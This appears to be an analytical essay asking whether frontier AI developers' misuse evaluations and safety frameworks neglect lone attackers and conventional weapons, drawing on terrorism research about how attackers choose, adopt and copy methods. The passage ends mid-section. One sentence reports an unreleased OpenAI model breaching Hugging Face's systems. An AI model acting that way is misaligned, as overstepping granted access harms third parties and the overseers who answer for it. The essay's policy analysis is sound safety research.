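# Do AI misuse threat models misjudge how lone attackers innovate?

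## What misuse evaluations assume about the attacker

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models test, usually before release, whether and how much the models would help someone do deliberate harm. Most of these tests, called misuse evaluations, deal with biology, chemistry and computer security. Many of the companies also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. Every evaluation relies on a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, by what route, with what means, and what would stop them. Terrorism researchers, drawing on real attacks and failed plots, report that lone attackers mostly copy earlier attackers, choose what is cheap and at hand, and often fail. People disagree about whether the companies' threat models account for such attackers.

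Ryan Brobst made the complaint most plainly in September 2026. He is deputy director of the Center on Military and Political Power at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. His opinion article in Breaking Defense, *Overlooking the obvious*, accuses US laboratories of concentrating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons while there is a "relative dearth of similar actions to address conventional threats". Conventional attacks use firearms, blades, vehicles or explosives.

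Brobst starts from the fact that terrorists kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, while there have been only a handful of chemical and biological attacks in recent decades and no radiological or nuclear ones. Many conventional plots fail because the plotters are incompetent or badly organised, and better access to information could fix some of these problems. To show how much deadlier attacks could become, Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing (5 deaths) with Oklahoma City (168), and San Bernardino (14) with the ISIS attacks in Paris (130), and attributes the difference within each pair largely to knowledge, planning and logistics.

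The pairs are the weakest part of the case. The Paris attackers had an organisation behind them and the Oklahoma City bombers had military training, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot supplies either. The evidence of neglect is also imprecise. Brobst cites the laboratories' hiring for CBRN safety roles, how often their risk reports mention CBRN, and their grants, but gives no counts for CBRN or conventional threats. Still, the central claim is specific enough to check against what the developers have published.

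### Lone actors, uplift and innovation

A lone actor is a person who plans and carries out ideological or grievance-driven violence without direction from a group. Most lone actors still have social ties.

Uplift is the difference AI makes to an attacker compared with what they could do without it. The most direct way to measure it is a trial with two groups. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial in which researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave novices a series of biosecurity knowledge tasks. Some participants could use several leading models, and the others had only ordinary internet search. Those with the models were about four times as accurate. That gap is the uplift for those people on those tasks, and it would differ for chemists or for people with a month to spend.

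The word "innovation" covers acts that have little in common. Invention means devising a new weapon or method. Adoption means taking up an existing technology, usually one made for another purpose. Emulation means copying a method after seeing others use it, so an emulator needs enough competence to follow the example but, unlike an inventor, doesn't need an original idea. A model could in principle help with any of these, and a test that detects help with one may miss help with another.

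### The thresholds, and the people in them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also commits the company to "evolve" the framework. That announcement plans changes to monitoring, security and model alignment, but does not mention conventional violence. The 2025 thresholds were still in use on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

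OpenAI's framework has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in a lower category, for research. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to the harm. Evaluators must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be "net new", meaning that it was not achievable with the tools of about 2021. And it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

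Conventional attacks by individuals kill too few people to meet the severity test. Brobst's deadliest example killed 168 people, and organisations carried out the few conventional terrorist attacks that killed thousands, such as those of September 11, 2001. A person who used AI to do alone what used to take a trained cell would seem to meet the "net new" criterion, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if it was previously impossible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

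OpenAI sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry, each assuming a different attacker. A model reaches the High threshold if it meaningfully helps "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" to "create known biological or chemical threats". It reaches the Critical threshold if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI therefore assumes that novices reproduce existing weapons and that only an expert or the model itself invents new ones. If the framework misjudges novices, it does so by covering only those who attempt one of the hardest weapons to copy.

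The cybersecurity thresholds include less detail about the attacker. A model counts as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", no matter who runs them, though OpenAI mentions "unilateral actors" when it explains the dangers of the Critical level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, but its structure dates from version 3.0 in February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic set thresholds in that version for chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage, and automated research and development. At the weapons thresholds, it commits to at least its "ASL-3" protections (classifiers that screen conversations, access controls, and security), whatever its competitors do.

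Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, described two kinds of attacker, in the wording Zhang collected. Known weapons were matched with "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and novel weapons with "threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)". OpenAI likewise assumes that amateurs reproduce known weapons and experts invent new ones. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for novel weapons in May "to better track the threat model of concern". Zhang found no description of a cyber attacker in the policy.

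In April 2026, Zhang surveyed version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated September 2025. The framework describes CBRN attackers as "low to medium resourced actors", which specifies their resources but not their training. DeepMind also reasons that the people who would gain most from CBRN help are probably unable to steal the model. For cybersecurity, Zhang records the phrase "well-resourced state actors", who are very different from a lone amateur.

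Developers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code names broad categories of systemic risk and leaves developers to define their own tiers within them. OpenAI did so in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May to meet both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). Its four categories are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The category descriptions refer to attackers as "malicious actors" for whom a model might lower "the barriers to entry", but the tiers are more specific. The middle CBRN tier describes a novice in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework, and the middle cyber offence tier concerns "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

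This document sets a far lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does. OpenAI includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of losses, in a single incident. The Oklahoma City and Paris attacks would both qualify. But none of the document's four categories covers conventional weapons, so an AI-assisted bombing that killed 100 people would meet the definition and still have no tier, threshold or scheduled test. The Preparedness Framework leaves out such an attack because it falls below that framework's severity bar, which cannot be the reason here. The reason may lie in the legal texts that OpenAI wrote this document to satisfy.

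The four documents are fairly typical. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the policies of all twelve developers that had published one by April 2026. Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert" for CBRN, and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, describes an "individual with only introductory biology experience". Meta describes "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" and, at a higher level, well-resourced groups of skilled ones. Magic, a small coding company, gives the most detailed description, of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker.

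The lone novice whom critics criticize is therefore partly a simplification. G42's policy describes an individual, but the other developers mostly do not say whether their novices act alone. The policies all rank attackers by skill and resources. None of the passages that Zhang quotes concerns how an attacker comes to prefer one kind of weapon over another.

### Conventional violence outside the frameworks

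Developers can answer Brobst that the frameworks were never meant to cover every harm. In a footnote where the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm, OpenAI writes that its safeguards as a whole also address many lesser harms, and that it sets the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid using their models for violent extremism. OpenAI also says that it builds safeguards against dangerous requests about building weapons and tests how reliably its models refuse them. Unlike a capability evaluation, such a test measures whether the model declines to help, not how much the help would have been worth to the person asking.

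OpenAI announced additions to these measures on October 30, 2026, about a month after Brobst's article. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even where the same detail is available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct past attacks, including the equipment used and how the attackers obtained it, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. These limits apply regardless of the user's age or reason for asking. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with any information the user could misuse. OpenAI is also working on ways for ChatGPT to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI will cut practical information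 about weapons for users under 18.

The restriction on past attacks is the most interesting of these for the study of lone actors. It addresses emulation, the one form of innovation that requires an earlier attack to copy, but does nothing against invention and little against adoption. No threshold in the frameworks addresses emulation of conventional attacks. OpenAI seems to have arrived, outside its framework, at a threat model closer to the one terrorism researchers use.

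OpenAI also said that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. It gave no breakdown either, so readers can't tell how many of the cases involved a planned attack, how many plans went unnoticed, or whether 200 is more than before. OpenAI plans to start publishing a Community Safety Report in early 2027, which may supply some of this information.

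Brobst wanted the laboratories to treat conventional threats as about equal in importance to CBRN, hire specialists in terrorism and conventional weapons, and weigh the probability of a threat as well as its magnitude. Brobst also wanted them to work with police and intelligence agencies to find suspicious accounts, even where no single exchange breaks the rules, and to strengthen the safeguards on questions about conventional weapons. OpenAI's October measures partly address these last two requests.

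OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model that crosses its High threshold in biology until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence, and the company publishes the scope of the tests and its reasons for going ahead. For conventional violence, the October measures have no such trigger. OpenAI can tighten or relax them, and a new model could be much more useful to a would-be bomber than the last one without crossing any threshold the company has published. OpenAI does police this kind of misuse, so "neglect" is too strong a word. Brobst could more fairly object that the company has not committed to measuring it.

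### What a capability test can and cannot inform

Even in biology and cybersecurity, measuring a capability is some distance from measuring a risk. Published risk models make the distance visible by splitting risk into factors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use four of them for each type of attack:

**risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack**

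The result is an expected amount of harm per year. Murray and colleagues estimate each factor first for a world with little or no AI, then for a world in which attackers have models of a given ability. The uplift in risk is the ratio of the second product to the first. Because the factors are multiplied, a change in one scales the total. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds and also leads 50% more people to try, because an attack now looks feasible. Risk triples (2 × 1.5), but a test of the model's technical help would measure only the doubling.

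Capability tests mainly provide evidence about an attacker's probability of success. Zhang lists three methods in common use. Automated assessments test the model without an attacker, using questions or tasks such as the 322 questions on laboratory problems that virologists wrote for one well-known test. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and look for dangerous help, which shows what the model can offer someone who knows what to ask. Uplift trials use novices, who most closely resemble the person described in the thresholds. All three methods can show that a model removes a technical obstacle. They may also provide evidence about damage, if the model would let the attacker make a more destructive weapon than they could make without it.

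Even the probability is only partly measured. OpenAI runs its evaluations on versions of a model that hardly ever refuse, with the best available supporting software, to "approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". This is sensible if the aim is to avoid underestimating the model, but it assumes a rather odd attacker, a beginner in biology who gets as much out of an AI system as a professional evaluator does. The score also leaves out everything that can go wrong away from the screen, such as the attacker losing their nerve or a relative calling the police.

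Evaluators cannot learn the number of actors or the number of attempts by testing a model, because these depend on how many people want to kill, how many of those would consider a biological weapon, and how often they would try again after a failure. Evaluators have to take these numbers from the record of past attacks or from expert judgement, or leave them unstated, as they do when they use only a capability threshold. Murray and colleagues write that under the usual "if-then" frameworks "risk itself is not measured", and so nobody can say how much a safeguard has reduced it.

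The team's own exercise indicates how uncertain estimates about attackers are. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one scenario, discussed their differences and estimated again. They disagreed far more about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the size of the damage than about the probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a count of attackers has no such limit. But the experts were working in a field with a steady flow of incidents and an industry that records them, and there is much less data on ideological violence by lone actors. Across the nine scenarios that the team modelled, all four factors contributed to the uplift and none accounted for most of it, which suggests that a method that measures only one or two of them will miss a good deal. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

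The formula has two limits that matter particularly for lone actors. First, it applies within a scenario, and total risk is the sum over all scenarios, so a kind of attack that nobody has written down counts as zero. The frameworks treat conventional attacks this way. Second, the formula has no term for substitution. If AI leads someone to switch from a simple method that usually works to a complicated one that usually fails, attempts fall in one scenario and rise in another, and total risk could go down. If AI helps the same person carry out the simple method properly, total risk goes up, but the results of biological and cyber tests don't change. Which outcome is more likely depends on how lone actors choose their methods.

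### Attempts to describe the attacker better

Zhang, who wrote the survey of attacker descriptions as a master's project at Tsinghua University in June 2026, proposes to fix part of this problem, arguing that a test can be realistic only for a particular attacker. Developers say they want their evaluations to reflect real adversaries, but describe those adversaries as "low skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms. This vagueness affects small technical decisions, such as whether to give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred when one success is enough to count it as capable. The right number depends on how much time and money the attacker has, and on whether the attacker could recognise the one good answer among ninety-nine bad ones.

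Zhang would have evaluators define the attacker in advance, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before they see the data. Zhang's taxonomy of attackers has six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Each has tiers that Zhang takes from research on terrorism, biosecurity and computer security. The closest precedent is a five-level RAND Corporation scale of operational capacity, used to judge who might steal a model's weights. Its second level covers cases such as one competent individual with a few weeks and up to 10,000 dollars.

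If developers adopted this scheme, two laboratories that tested whether their models help "novices" could at least check whether they meant the same kind of person. The scheme would also separate traits that the word "novice" combines, such as knowledge of biology, money and patience, which can vary independently.

All six attributes in Zhang's taxonomy describe what an attacker has, not what the attacker wants, whom they admire, which earlier attacks they have read about or how they settle on a method. Zhang also limits the taxonomy to CBRN and offensive cyber misuse because these are the most prominent in the literature on AI risk. This excludes conventional attacks. The taxonomy would make the estimate of success in a biological scenario more realistic, but it wouldn't help estimate how many people would attempt such an attack.

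Some critics think developers err in the opposite direction from the one Brobst describes, by focusing too narrowly on the lone terrorist with a pandemic virus. They say developers give too little thought to states and organised groups, which have the staff, money and patience that a difficult weapon requires. They add that testing whether a model helps with a virus is a poor substitute for testing whether it helps with chemical weapons or explosives, because the technical steps are different. They also say that companies without access to classified intelligence can't know what hostile states and groups are attempting.

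The frameworks neglect groups less than this criticism suggests. Anthropic's policy covers expert-backed teams, Meta's covers groups with extensive resources, and DeepMind's covers states, at least for cyber risks. Anthropic has also considered state weapons programs. Zhang notes that in February 2026 the company conceded it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

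The complaint about stand-ins is stronger. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as the indicator for the whole biological and chemical category because biological weapons could do more harm. That is a reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that a model's biology score predicts how much the model would help with chemistry, let alone explosives. On intelligence, OpenAI largely agrees with its critics in the case of nuclear weapons, which it believes nobody can fully study outside a classified setting.

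Brobst would spend additional money on bombs and guns, while these critics would spend it on states and organised groups. They agree that a good result against one imagined attacker is weak evidence about the others. How much this matters for lone actors depends on what they have actually picked up and used without anyone directing them.

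## How violent actors choose a technology

Terrorism researchers explain why attackers prefer guns, explosives, knives and vehicles to CBRN weapons by looking at the conditions a technology has to meet before anyone attacks with it. It has to be available, and someone has to notice a harmful use for it, usually one its makers didn't intend. That use has to suit the attacker's aims and beliefs, and the attacker has to find it easy and reliable enough to carry out. The order can vary, since some people become fascinated with a weapon first and find reasons to use it afterwards.

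### From availability to use

Availability depends partly on who develops a technology. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) distinguishes closed from open innovation. In closed innovation, governments pay for expensive systems such as nuclear weapons and restrict who may learn about them. In open innovation, companies sell to anyone and want their customers to experiment. Cronin's main historical example of an open technology is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867. People could buy explosives from a hardware store or by post. Anarchists, who didn't need to understand the chemistry, soon used dynamite in what became the first global wave of modern terrorism.

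The Kalashnikov rifle began as a military weapon, but factories in the Warsaw Pact countries, Egypt and China made so many that large numbers reached the black market. In War on the Rocks, a reviewer of Cronin's work concludes that the rifle's spread mattered as much as its invention.

Somebody has to see that a product could be a weapon before it becomes one, so availability alone is not enough. Researchers describe this step using the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance", which means whatever an environment lets an animal do. A tree affords shelter, food or a view, depending on the animal. A technology's affordances likewise depend on the user as well as the object, and they may differ from what the designer intended. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA discovered that a cheap gadget for motorists worked reliably in its bombs.

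A hidden affordance is a use that an object permits but people don't easily notice. A false affordance is a use that someone believes an object permits when it doesn't. If affordances depend on the user, the same weapon can be a real option for a trained team and a false one for a beginner. An AI model could point out a hidden affordance to a person who would have missed it. It could also create a false one by persuading a beginner that an impractical weapon was practical.

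People may see a use for a technology and still reject it. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, report that Salafi-jihadists, the movement that includes al-Qaeda and Islamic State, usually treat technology as morally neutral, even when their enemies make it. Racially motivated extremists are more suspicious of technology companies and tend to prefer tools from their own movement.

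In *Policing Terrorism*, a manual for American police chiefs that the Justice Department's COPS Office published in 2008, the criminologists Graeme Newman and Ronald Clarke give practical reasons why attackers may avoid weapons of mass destruction. Such weapons might kill the attackers' own sympathisers or reduce the attackers' public support, and many groups don't want destruction on that scale. Environmental extremists, for instance, tend to choose small attacks that fit a narrow political aim.

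Other groups want a sophisticated weapon for its own sake. Comparative research on terrorist organisations has found that fascination with a technology, or with innovation itself, is the most important factor in whether a group innovates. This finding is hard to reconcile with any theory in which attackers simply weigh benefits against drawbacks.

### Cronin's criteria and MURDEROUS

*Power to the People* (Cronin, 2020) lists ten criteria that make a technology attractive to violent people. They favour technology that is affordable and easy to obtain, carry, hide and learn to use. It is also sold to the public, works well, serves several purposes, can be modified by its users, and is "mature", meaning no longer at the cutting edge. Cronin also expects such technologies to arrive in clusters, as smartphones, drones and 3D printers did, so that people can combine them.

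Newman and Clarke list nine properties that make a weapon attractive to terrorists, with initials that spell MURDEROUS: multipurpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Removable means that one or two people can carry the weapon, enjoyable that using it is exciting, and safe that it doesn't endanger the attacker. They suspect that availability matters most. The reasoning behind the list comes from crime prevention. In *Situational Crime Prevention and the Control of Terrorism*, Clarke and Newman (2007) see no fundamental difference between terrorism and other crime, and want governments to reduce the opportunities for each form of attack, including access to weapons.

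The lists have nineteen entries between them and overlap a good deal. Security researchers who compared them in May 2026 reduced the entries to three dimensions. Capability is what the technology can do, or what the attacker thinks it can do. Availability is how easily the attacker can exploit it. Effect is what it achieves, physically and in the minds of people the attacker wants to frighten or impress.

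| Dimension | Cronin's criteria | MURDEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | multi-use, transportable, concealable, mature, customisable | multipurpose, removable, reliable |
| Availability | accessible, cheap, simple to use, commercially available | undetectable, obtainable, uncomplicated, safe |
| Effect | effective | destructive, enjoyable |

Some of the sorting is debatable. "Concealable" counts as a capability and "undetectable" as a kind of availability, although the two words mean nearly the same thing.

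A more serious weakness, which the same researchers acknowledge, is that nobody has empirically tested either list. Newman and Clarke write that they arrived at theirs "by trying to think like terrorists", and that research could refine it. Cronin worked mainly from dynamite and the Kalashnikov, and Newman and Clarke illustrate their criteria with other familiar weapons, so those weapons should be expected to fit. A fair test would also include products that are just as cheap, simple and portable but that terrorists have ignored.

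The political scientist Deborah Avant comes close to making this point in Law, Avant and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-14* (2021), a scholarly discussion of Cronin's book. She objects that almost all the criteria also describe technologies that do good. Most products in a supermarket are cheap, portable and simple to use. The lists can therefore help analysts rule technologies out, but they leave thousands in and are little help in predicting which one a particular person will pick.

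The lists also have no weights to show how much each attribute matters. Manufacturers have produced an estimated 700,000 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles since the 1970s, and Newman and Clarke believed that many were in the hands of terrorists hostile to the United States. The missiles are portable and destructive, yet Newman and Clarke knew of none that terrorists had fired at an American airliner. They explain this by a general preference for guns and explosives, but the list was supposed to explain that preference. Presumably the difficulty of using the missiles outweighed their other attractions, although nobody could have predicted that from a list without weights.

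Different groups would probably weigh the criteria differently. In *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, Jackson and Frelinger (2007) randomly sampled incidents from a RAND database and found that terrorist organisations differed significantly in their choice of weapons. A single ranking of weapons by attractiveness would therefore misrepresent the preferences of at least some groups.

### Knowledge that instructions leave out

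How easy a technology is to use depends on the user's skill, and people acquire much of their skill by doing rather than reading. *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups* (Jackson, 2001) used research on how companies adopt technology to analyse how terrorist groups do it. According to Broekaert and Clarke, Jackson has since emphasised that successful innovation takes both explicit knowledge, which can be written in a manual, and tacit knowledge, which people have to learn by practice. A file explaining how to print a weapon is explicit knowledge, while the experience gained from designing, printing and testing several is tacit. Michael Kenney, another terrorism researcher, similarly distinguishes abstract technical knowledge from practical experience. Kenney considers the experience far more valuable, and thinks this is why groups give priority to learning by doing.

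Islamic State, for example, made its vehicle bombs steadily more lethal through trial and error in the mid-2010s. Their quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, which Broekaert and Clarke attribute mainly to the deaths of so many skilled engineers. Any written instructions could still have been available after those engineers died. But an army had surrounded the city, and shortages of parts and time must also have made the work harder, so the loss of skill may not fully explain the decline.

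Tacit knowledge also helps explain why terrorists have so rarely used CBRN weapons. The best-known attack came in March 1995, when the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Newman and Clarke put the toll at 12 dead and thousands injured. Aum had money, its own premises and scientifically trained members, which very few violent groups have, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, many experts saw the subway attack as the violation of a long-standing taboo. The same year, Chechen separatists left a radiological device in a Moscow park, but it never exploded, and neither incident started a trend.

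Al-Qaeda spent years trying to produce or acquire weapons materials. It recruited scientists, built laboratories and made several abortive attempts in different countries. It may have developed workable chemical devices, but it has never demonstrated a serious ability to attack with them. The Council of Europe's *Report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology by terrorist actors* (2025) cites the program as an example of money failing to buy the expertise a new technology requires. Islamic State got further with chemical weapons. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) attributes this partly to the territory it governed, where it could use university facilities and experiment in relative safety.

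An individual who is already an expert can succeed where these organisations struggled. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an Army biodefence scientist with many years of laboratory experience.

These cases are consistent with a shortage of tacit knowledge, but they don't separate its effect from that of other obstacles. Al-Qaeda also lost its refuge in Afghanistan after the American invasion, materials are hard to get, and most violent people have probably never wanted such a weapon. Al-Qaeda seems to have pursued these weapons for strategic reasons, while Aum's interest may have come largely from its leader's psychology. A checklist of practical advantages is therefore better suited to an organisation like al-Qaeda than to one like Aum. Lone actors could resemble either, and they don't need anyone else to approve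 their reasons.

The barrier may also have fallen. Cronin counts gene-editing tools among the technologies that have become open, so equipment that only specialists could once obtain is now on general sale. Buyers may still lack the skill to use it, but a chatbot might make up for some of that because, unlike a manual, it can respond to a description of what went wrong. Experiments could test how much it helps by comparing novices who do laboratory work with and without AI.

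### Late adopters and pioneers

Governments have often expected terrorists to be more innovative than they were. In the years after September 11, Western leaders warned about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and in 2009 President Obama warned of attacks by "a few key strokes on the computer". By May 2026 nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, but terrorists had learned how much harm they could do with knives and vehicles.

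Most violent actors adopt technology as most consumers do, according to researchers at NCITE, an American centre for counterterrorism research. In an article for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, they write that about 85% of consumers take up a new product in the middle of its life or later. Violent actors who follow this pattern wait until a technology is affordable, widely available, easy to use and proven. But a few are pioneers, and the researchers warn that counterterrorism officials who treat all terrorists as late adopters will have a dangerous blind spot.

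Their main example is Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Texas. In 1984 he set up the Aryan Nations Liberty Net, a group of computer bulletin boards on which white supremacists could share propaganda over telephone lines. Fewer than one in ten Americans owned a computer at the time. Beam travelled the country with a Commodore 64, a popular home computer, to show the system to sceptical comrades. He also developed the idea of leaderless resistance, in which people act without an organisation that the government could infiltrate.

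Beam was clearly ahead of the public, but his case is weak evidence about weapons because he was promoting a means of communication. Terrorists have been quick to exploit new means of communication since the nineteenth century, from cheap newspapers to television and social media, but slower to adopt new means of attack. The Liberty Net also fits Cronin's criteria fairly well, since it needed only a telephone line, a modem and a home computer that anyone could buy. Beam's contribution was to see a use for this equipment before others did and then to persuade them.

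NCITE's researchers add that Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, owned two Commodore 64s and was captivated by the internet when young. They don't show that this had anything to do with the bombing. Their better examples are Islamic State and the Houthis in Yemen, two early users of armed drones, but both had territory, money and many members.

The argument still gives some reason to keep unlikely attackers in a threat model. If most violent actors are late adopters, evaluators can expect most attempts to involve familiar technology, but one pioneer with an exceptionally destructive weapon could do more harm than all the other attackers combined. Past cases give little idea of how likely that is because so few involve pioneers.

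### From groups to individuals

Almost all of this research is about organisations, which makes it hard to apply to lone actors, starting with how it defines innovation. Lubrano (2023), in *Navigating Terrorist Innovation*, describes terrorist innovation in general as under-researched and holds that a group innovates only if it changes a substantial part of how it operates. Dass prefers a broader definition by the political scientist Adam Dolnik, under which a group innovates if it introduces a method it has not used before or improves one it has. A person who attacks only once has no established way of operating to change, so they could never innovate under Lubrano's definition. Under Dolnik's, almost any attack they made would count as innovation, even one with a kitchen knife, because the method would be new to them.

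Groups and lone actors also have different resources. According to Dass, a group's capacity to innovate depends on its leaders' goals, its members' technical skill, its access to money and hardware, and other people it can learn from. Islamic State created a specialised drone unit and recruited people with backgrounds in science and engineering. Lone actors have to learn every skill and pay for everything themselves. Dass calls the transfer of knowledge the most important external factor, and for groups, trainers often travel to teach in person. Lone actors mostly have to rely on what they can read or watch, which is largely explicit knowledge.

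Groups can also retain what their members learn. When one bomb-maker's device fails, a colleague may work out why and build a better one. Lone actors who die or go to prison seldom get a second attempt, though others may study what they did.

The Council of Europe gives similar reasons why terrorists had not carried out drone attacks in Europe by August 2025, even though drones had become cheaper and propaganda had repeatedly encouraged such attacks. It says hierarchical groups are more likely to develop new attack methods over a long period, while the threat in Europe comes mainly from lone actors and small cells without that structure. But it also mentions cost, effective policing and doubts about reliability, so the lack of hierarchy is only one possible cause.

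Individuals are in some respects freer than groups, because they have no commander to veto a strange idea and no doctrine to revise. The Council of Europe observes that loosely organised movements can respond faster to an opportunity than hierarchical ones, and that younger attackers may already be familiar with a technology from ordinary life. Individuals can probably consider more ideas than groups can, but carry out fewer of them.

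The criteria on the lists may also change in importance for a lone attacker. Political scientists who compared over 350 terrorist organisations argued that a group with few recruits tends to avoid guns in a campaign of violence, because guns put the shooter at more risk. By that reasoning, a lone actor, who has no recruits, should avoid them most. Yet Matthew Ormsbee, a US Air Force captain who reviewed *Power to the People* for Air University Press, includes lone mass shooters among those who came to favour the Kalashnikov and its derivatives. This is probably because someone who plans a single attack has no campaign to sustain. An attacker who expects to die cares little about a weapon's safety, but cares more about its simplicity than a group would because nobody is there to help.

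Cronin's criteria seem to fit at least some individuals. Broekaert and Clarke apply them to the Islamic State-inspired attacker who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. He used smart glasses for reconnaissance and rented the truck from a private owner through a rental service. Any adult could have legally obtained both the glasses and the truck. But a single case chosen because it fits the criteria doesn't test them, and Avant's objection applies here too, because the same criteria describe most of what was in the attacker's home.

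### Chatbots against the same criteria

Chatbots are readily available because they are cheap or free, legal, and easy to use without training. Access isn't universal. In 2025, only 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique used the internet, and both countries face severe terrorist threats. But almost any lone actor could use a chatbot in the countries where such actors are the main concern.

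It is less clear whether chatbots count as undetectable and safe. A conversation at home feels private, but companies monitor accounts. OpenAI made at least 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that some users misjudge the risk. But a company cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer.

On capability, chatbots are multi-use, portable and customisable almost by definition. Their reliability depends on the subject and the user. A beginner may act on a wrong answer that an expert would often spot, which could create a false affordance. Better models make fewer such mistakes, so chatbots have been scoring higher on this criterion.

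As weapons, chatbots score worst on effect, because a conversation injures nobody directly. Ormsbee makes a related criticism of Cronin's book, arguing that it is a "significant leap" from dynamite and the Kalashnikov, which were made to blast and to kill, to social media or 3D printing. The same applies to chatbots. Their effect comes from what the attacker does with their help, so it is more useful to ask how a chatbot changes the scores of other technologies.

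AI advice can make a weapon less complicated for an unskilled user, and perhaps more reliable. It does much less to make the materials easier to obtain or safer to handle. A conventional method already meets most of the criteria, so a little advice might remove the only remaining obstacle, such as poor planning. A biological weapon fails several criteria at once, and good advice would fix only some of them. If lone actors choose as the lists imply, most of those who use AI will use it to carry out familiar kinds of attack more competently.

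The security researchers who combined the two lists similarly judged that generative AI makes research and propaganda more efficient, but they found little evidence that it gives terrorists new methods of attack. They concluded that analysts often overstate the risk. Broekaert and Clarke are more worried. They think AI makes the worst scenarios more severe and the more likely ones only moderately more severe, but they point out that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects. Both assessments date from the first half of 2026 and rely heavily on what terrorists had done by then, mostly with weaker models than those now on sale.

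This could change under Cronin's criteria. Whether a technology is "simple to use" depends on the user, and a model that could perform the difficult steps, instead of explaining them, would make some complicated weapons simple. The attacker would still need equipment and materials, but very little tacit knowledge. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology partly covers this possibility.

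## How attack methods spread by copying

Attackers use very few of the thousands of products that fit Cronin's criteria, in large part because they copy one another. Someone who repeats a known attack has already seen that the method can work.

The view that terrorists lack imagination is old. As Gill, Braddock and colleagues recount in *Islamic State Propaganda as a Precedent?*, the psychologist Ariel Merari wrote in 1999 that terrorism had barely changed in 25 years. In 2007 Adam Dolnik surveyed half a century of operations and found very few that seemed creative. Researchers have since studied innovation more, but find that much of it consists of small adjustments to existing methods.

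### From publicity to repetition

Copying starts with publicity. People learn of an attack, and a few of them identify with the attacker or notice that the method worked. One of them decides to do something similar, with small changes to suit a different cause, place or level of skill. If that attack also gets attention, someone else may copy it.

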